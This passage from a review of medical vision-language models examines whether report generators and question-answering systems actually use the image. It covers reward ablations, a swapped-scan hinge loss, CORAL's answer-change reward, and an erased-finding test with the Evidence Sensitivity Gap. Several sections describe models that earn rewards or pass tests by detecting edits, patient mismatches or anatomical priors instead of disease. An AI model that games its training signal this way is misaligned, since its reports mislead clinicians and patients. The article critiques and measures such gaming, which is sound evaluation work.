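| Both | 7.89 | 27.12 | 32.25 | 55.25 | 23.73 |

Using the factual reward alone gave worse results than using neither reward on four of the five scores. Musinguzi and colleagues suggest that the factual reward alone reinforces wrong associations between regions and text. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because these runs used a quarter of the reinforcement learning data and the validation set, with no estimate of how much the scores vary between runs. Using the spatial reward alone also gave worse results than using neither on three scores.

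All five scores in the "factual only" row are identical to those of another run, in which the team kept both rewards and lowered the IoU threshold to 0. Two different training set-ups are unlikely to give the same five scores to two decimal places, so the paper may report one run twice. If so, it is unclear whether that run, which did worse than the one with neither reward, used a spatial reward.

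Using both rewards gave the best scores, but a model can earn much of the spatial reward without examining the scan closely. A box of the right size and height passes the 0.25 threshold even if it is shifted sideways by almost 60% of its width. The regions are anatomical, and CURE's partial success with a black image showed that a model can locate some of them by learning where organs usually are. The factual reward compares text with text. Musinguzi and colleagues tested their model only on correct scans, and they acknowledge that it may have learned to maximise the reward without genuine visual understanding.

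### Training with another patient's scans

Patel and Liu put a mismatched image into the training loss itself. While teaching BrainDiff to compare two studies, they replaced the earlier scans with those of a randomly chosen patient and added a penalty, called a hinge:

penalty = relu(0.5 − (nll_swap − nll_true))

The term nll_true is the usual training loss, the negative log-likelihood of the reference report, computed with the correct earlier scans. The term nll_swap is the same loss computed with the wrong earlier scans. The function relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0.

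Suppose nll_true is 1.20 and nll_swap is 1.30. The wrong scans raise the loss by 0.10, which is 0.40 short of the required 0.50, so the penalty is 0.40. If nll_swap is 1.80, the difference is 0.60 and the penalty is 0. A model that ignores the earlier scans has a difference of 0 and a penalty of 0.50. The total loss includes half of this penalty.

A model can reduce the penalty by predicting the report better with the right scans or worse with the wrong ones, but only the first improves its reports. When the wrong scans come from another patient, the brain also has a different shape from the one in the later study, so the model could learn to detect that mismatch without detecting any disease.

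Patel and Liu combined the hinge with report dropout, which withholds the earlier report on 30% of training steps so that the model sometimes has to write from the scans alone. The combination raised the image effect from 0.0263 to 0.0387, an increase of 0.0124 (95% interval 0.0056 to 0.0194).

| Scans | Score without hinge and dropout | Score with hinge and dropout | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's own | 0.3896 | 0.3837 | −0.0059 |
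| Another patient's | 0.3633 | 0.3450 | −0.0183 |
| Image effect | 0.0263 | 0.0387 | +0.0124 |

All of the increase comes from lower scores with the wrong scans. BrainDiff became more dependent on receiving the right scans, but its reports on those scans got slightly worse.

Patel and Liu also changed the order in which BrainDiff learned its tasks. It first learned to locate lesions and name diseases from 109,253 examples, then to write reports on single studies, for which it had no earlier report to copy, and finally to compare two studies. Combining this curriculum with the hinge and dropout gives four image effects.

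| | Without hinge and dropout | With hinge and dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Without curriculum | 0.0156 | 0.0266 |
| With curriculum | 0.0263 | 0.0387 |

Each intervention added between 0.011 and 0.012 to the image effect, with or without the other, and together they raised it by a factor of about 2.5. The curriculum's contribution is more convincing because the models in the left column never trained on the hinge, so their improvement cannot come from the hinge's practice at telling right scans from swapped ones. The curriculum does include a small loss term that contrasts each sentence with images from other studies, but this term resembles the test less than the hinge does.

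Patel and Liu also compared the full curriculum with two shortened versions, all with the hinge and dropout. Report quality was essentially the same for all three, but the image effect ranged from 0.0266 to 0.0387, so report scores alone can miss differences in how much a generator depends on the image.

Because the hinge closely resembles the swap test, Patel and Liu added a test not used in training. They gave BrainDiff the two studies in reverse order and left the earlier report unchanged. A model that compares the scans should describe a growing tumour as shrinking. The share of reports that reversed direction rose from 0.225 to 0.273 with the hinge and dropout, but the 95% interval for the difference (−0.022 to +0.119) includes zero. Patel and Liu treat the result as support for the swap test, not as independent evidence.

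### Harder swaps in question answering

A random patient is an easy contrast, so Zafar and colleagues looked for wrong images that resembled the right ones. Their system CORAL, which they describe in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, answers questions and does not write reports. They trained it from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the reward:

r = 1 if the answer is correct + 0.5 if the answer changes with the wrong image

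For each question, the wrong image was a hard negative, meaning the most similar image whose recorded answer was different.

The second part of the reward credits any change of answer, even from one wrong answer to another. The recorded answer also appears to belong to the retrieved image's own question, so the original question may have the same correct answer for both images, in which case the reward encourages a mistake.

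Zafar and colleagues tested CORAL on 400 questions from four benchmarks. The table gives percentages of questions. The row for answers that were right only with the correct image is calculated from the other published figures.

| | Before training | CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the correct image | 56.5 | 63.3 |
| Right with a patch-shuffled image | 43.8 | 46.8 |
| Right with no image | 34.5 | 50.8 |
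| Right only with the correct image, not the patch-shuffled one | 26.8 | 22.5 |
| Right only with the patch-shuffled image | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| Same answer with both | 51.8 | 69.8 |

Accuracy rose by 6.7 points (95% interval 0.75 to 12.5). Zafar and colleagues also emphasise that the Visual Hallucination Rate, their name for the share of answers that were right only with the patch-shuffled image, fell by 8.0 points. The Visual Reliance Score, here calculated with patch-shuffled images, rose from 12.8 to 16.5 points, but the interval for the change includes zero.

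The other rows make it doubtful that CORAL depends more on the image. It gave the same answer to the correct and the patch-shuffled image 69.8% of the time, up from 51.8%, and fewer of its correct answers needed the correct image. The Visual Hallucination Rate fell at least partly because the answers changed less often. Accuracy with no image rose by 16 points, so CORAL also became much better at answering from the question alone. Zafar and colleagues report the increase in unchanged answers as an unfavourable result and note that the training and test questions come from overlapping benchmarks.

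### Erasing the finding and asking again

Replacing the whole picture changes much more than the finding. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision–Language Models*, used editing software to remove only the finding, for both training and testing. This is also question answering. The main test has 507 cases from colonoscopy, chest X-ray, breast ultrasound, brain MRI and a mixed collection of CT and MRI. Where an expert had outlined a finding, Gurram asked the same question about three versions of the picture:

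- In the original, the finding is visible.
- In the erased version, the software has filled the outlined area with tissue-like texture, so the correct answer is that the finding is absent.
- In the control version, the software has filled an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the finding alone, so the correct answer is that it is present.

The test also includes unedited images from patients without the finding. The main measure is the Evidence Sensitivity Gap, or ESG:

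ESG = share of findings denied in erased images − share denied in control images

Referring the case to a clinician also counts as a denial. The ESG is 0 both for a model that ignores the image and for one that denies the finding whenever it detects an edit.

Gurram tested nine frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and trained a much smaller model, MedScope-4B, from Qwen3.5-4B. The table shows some of the results.

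| Model | Correct when the finding is visible | Claims the erased finding | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 0.758 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 0.470 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 0.269 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, before training | 75.8% | 42.0% | 0.338 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.4% | 5.5% | 0.146 |

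All nine frontier models still reported between 41.1% and 61.6% of the erased findings as present. Gurram also tested three of them on 150 cases with cautious prompts, worked examples, more reasoning and higher image resolution, and the rates stayed between 36.8% and 66.2%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported fewer erased findings than MedScope-4B, but only because it rarely reported any findings.

The software did not always remove every sign of disease, so these rates do not measure invention alone. Two trainee physicians, who did not know which images Gurram had edited, still reported the finding in 35 of 64 readings (54.7%) of images from which it had been erased. They also reported a finding in 23 of 64 readings of unedited images that had none.

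The erasures were most convincing in colonoscopy, where the physicians reported polyps about as rarely in erased images as in healthy ones. In the erased colonoscopy images, the frontier models together reported 45% of the erased polyps as present, and MedScope-4B reported 1%. On chest X-rays, which are the most relevant to report generation, the physicians still reported the erased finding in 9 of 12 readings. MedScope-4B also did worse on chest X-rays, reporting 17% of the erased findings as present, with an ESG of 0.51.

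The edited images account for most of MedScope-4B's improvement. When Gurram removed them from the first stage of training, the average ESG over three runs fell from 0.741 to 0.279. Replacing them with healthy images, so that "absent" was the right answer equally often, gave an ESG of only 0.215. The improvement therefore did not come only from the model learning to say "absent" more often.

Gurram also tested whether the untrained model had the information it needed, using a simple classifier on the model's internal activations. The classifier had to distinguish images with the finding erased from images edited just outside the finding. Its AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.87 before training, depending on the software, and between 0.85 and 0.90 afterwards. But on 54 validation cases, the untrained model denied the finding only 2 to 13 percentage points more often when it had been erased. Evidence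 about the finding had reached the language model but had little effect on its answers, as one would expect if a strong language prior determined them.

### Fewer false claims without better discrimination

Gurram then tried to improve on this recipe with twelve more changes to the training or the system, including reinforcement learning, losses that reward consistent answers, training the image encoder, and having several models check one another. According to Gurram, every apparent gain came from shifting the answer threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be before the model reports a finding.

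In an invented example, a model looks at 100 images with a finding and 100 from which it has gone.

| Threshold | Claims visible findings | Claims erased findings | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 50% | 0.40 |
| High | 75% | 35% | 0.40 |

Raising the threshold removes 15 false claims but also 15 real findings. A paper that reported only the false claims would show a clear improvement, even though the model is no better at telling images with a finding from images without one.

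One of Gurram's comparisons followed this pattern closely. It included a model trained on ordinary images and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. On data from outside the training sources, this model reported 12.9% of the erased findings, compared with 20.0% for the model from the first stage of the MedScope recipe. But it was correct on only 48.5% of the images that showed a finding, compared with 58.7% for the MedScope model, and its ESG was slightly lower.

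Gurram's conclusion is a little too strong for the experiment as a whole, which found no reliable gain in discrimination but did not rule one out. All the intervals that Gurram recorded for the change in ESG include zero, but they also allow for small gains. For one of the consistency losses, the interval runs from −0.006 to +0.047. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the ESG on the new data by 0.083, narrowly missing the criterion Gurram had set in advance, but Gurram published no interval for this change.

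In a later check, Gurram added a training term, modelled on CORAL's, that trained the model to change its answer when a similar image without the finding replaced the original. The ESG did not improve on erasures made with software not used in training (change −0.028, interval −0.073 to +0.017). Swapping the whole image, even for a carefully chosen one, was too easy a task to teach the model about one small finding. The model already separated the two images by far more than the term required, so the term rarely affected training.

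A model that depends on the image can still miss disease. On chest X-rays from another source, MedScope-4B missed all 48 cases of pneumothorax. Its first training stage had included only four images of the condition, and the correct answer to 80% of the training questions that named it was "No". Gurram later retrained the model with more pneumothorax patients in every stage. The new version found 53 of 100 cases in new patients and raised 5 false alarms in 100 patients without the condition, while its main test results barely changed. The original model had learned a new prior, that pneumothorax is absent, which could not be detected from its high ESG on other findings.

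### Keeping a second test out of training

A model trained on an image-dependence test may score better only because it has learned the test. In Gurram's experiments, a model trained on erased images without control edits had an ESG of 0.708 on the main test. But when Gurram edited a different part of the image with software not used in training, the model reported 43.2% of the findings that were still there as absent. It had learned to treat an edited image as a sign that a finding was absent. Adding control edits to the training reduced this error rate to 16.0%.

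The same thing can happen to a whole system. One of the twelve variants checked its own claims by erasing the relevant region of the image and repeating the question. It had the best overall result on the main test, but the test used the same erasing software. On images that Gurram edited with two other programs, it had no better ESG than the version it was meant to improve on, and it reported 6.1 percentage points more of the erased findings.

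Choosing among many methods based on one test carries a similar risk, even without training on that test. Gurram compared 128 rules for combining the stored outputs of several models into a final answer. On one half of the validation cases, 19 rules met the criteria for improvement, but none of those 19 met them on the other half.

Using new patients does not satisfy the second test if the image changes in the same way as in training. MedScope-4B's results with unfamiliar software are therefore stronger evidence. On 125 cases, its ESG was 0.752 with one of the programs used in training, and 0.664 and 0.640 with two programs not used in training. It lost some of its advantage but still did better than the three frontier models in that comparison.

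Report generators likewise need tests that differ from their training. If a team rewards accurate boxes, it can blank the image and count how many boxes remain correct. If it rewards image-text similarity, it can swap the scans and compare the findings in the two reports. For BrainDiff, which trained on swapped scans, the team could keep both of a patient's own studies and erase a new lesion from the later one. If the generator wrote "new lesion" because of what the scan showed, it should stop reporting the lesion after the edit. A control edit elsewhere in the brain should leave the sentence unchanged.
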